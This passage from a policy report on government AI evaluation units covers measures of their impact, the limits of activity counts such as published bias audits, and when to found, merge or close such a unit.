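| Evaluations that changed a purchase | Contracts that a buyer refused, delayed or amended because of a test | 1 a year | Ask the buyer what the contract would have said without the test |
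| Incidents closed | Cases with a fix or an explanation, and a reply to the person who reported | 80 percent within 60 days | Count cases that people had to report again |
| Warnings acted on | Time from a foreign warning to the first instruction to a local user | 1 working day | Send an unannounced practice warning |
| Tests that a second person can run | Tests that a colleague has repeated from the written records | All of them | Have the colleague do it while the author is on leave |

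These numbers will be small. One changed contract in a year may look poor beside another ministry's claim to have trained 10,000 people, but it's much better evidence that the country can act on a risk. Some purchases will go ahead unchanged because the product passed. The team should report those separately, because counting them as failures would give it a reason to find fault with every product.

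Misleading measures of progress mostly count activity. A government can publish a strategy without carrying it out, and course enrollment figures include people who quit after the first lesson. Certificates can mislead too, since a company can hold one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, while its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Even counting audits can give a misleading picture of progress. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to have them audited for bias every year. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered published an audit, and those that did reported acceptable results. An official who looked only at the published audits would see a perfect pass rate but learn almost nothing about the more than 95 percent of employers that published none.

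### When to found an institute, and when to close a unit

A separate institute makes sense when a unit has outgrown its host, and a government should be able to show that all of these conditions hold:

- For two years, ministries and regulators have asked for more evaluations than the unit could do, and have used the results.
- The government has committed core funding for about five years, enough to cover salaries without donors.
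- The unit has kept most of its testers and can fill new posts at the pay the law allows.
- The founding law or decree would protect the institute's right to publish.
- The host's size, rules or powers prevent work that a separate body could do.

Germany may meet the last condition. Pralle and colleagues point out that developers may fear that if they tell the nucleus something in confidence, the network regulator will use it to ask the European Commission to act against them. A country that tests only released models can leave its testers with a regulator for much longer.

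Independence also requires legal work. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) asks for a German law that would exempt the institute from public pay limits and eventually give it access to classified material. Bitkom also wants one ministry clearly in charge and no duplication of the two agencies' work. If a government can't settle these points, its new institute would be subject to the existing restrictions.

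A separate institute with fewer than about 25 staff would probably spend too much of its money on overheads. It would have to employ its own people for accounts, recruitment and security, whom a host organisation would otherwise provide. Three such posts make up 10% of a staff of 30, but 30% of a staff of 10.

A unit should merge with another team if both test the same products for the same buyers, or if it has had no working tester for six months. It should also merge if a regional body can do its tests faster and national officials can still get answers from that body. It should close if two yearly reviews in a row find that nobody used its evaluations or advice, and a new lead or host hasn't helped. A year with few incidents isn't a good enough reason to close it.

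Before a unit closes, its lead should hand the test sets, records and developer contacts to a named official elsewhere. The address for incident reports has to keep working under its new owner, since people will go on using it for years.
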